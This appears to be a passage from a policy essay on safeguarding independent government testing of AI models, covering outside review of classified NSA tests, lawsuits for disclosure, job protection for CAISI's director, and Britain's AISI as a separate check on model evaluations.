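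Outside experts could also check classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers to review the NSA's standard, and suggests a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses as one option. DOT&E's experience suggests a weakness in that plan, because an agency that pays its reviewer can also end the contract. The institute managed the Pentagon's weapons test data until the 2025 reorganization ended its support for DOT&E, and staff then lost access to the central data for about two months. Congress could fund the reviewers separately or require the agency to give notice before dismissing them.

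Lawsuits can make the government release a little information. Protect Democracy's suit produced the list of withheld records, but the group hasn't obtained the text of the testing framework. Judges usually defer to the government on classified material, so a suit is better for learning what officials are withholding than for obtaining it.

Congress could protect the testers by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and requiring the commerce secretary to explain any dismissal in writing. A ban on dismissal without cause would be stronger, but courts might strike it down. A written explanation would at least have given Khanna an answer about Burns.

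Britain's AISI provides a safeguard that no American official controls, because it can publish its findings about a model even when CAISI can't, as long as companies keep giving it access and British ministers allow it. The joint work on Kimi K3 gave both governments the same results. The reported American request to test models first would weaken this safeguard, since AISI would have less time to test a new model before its release, and a company under pressure from Washington might not share the model with AISI at all.
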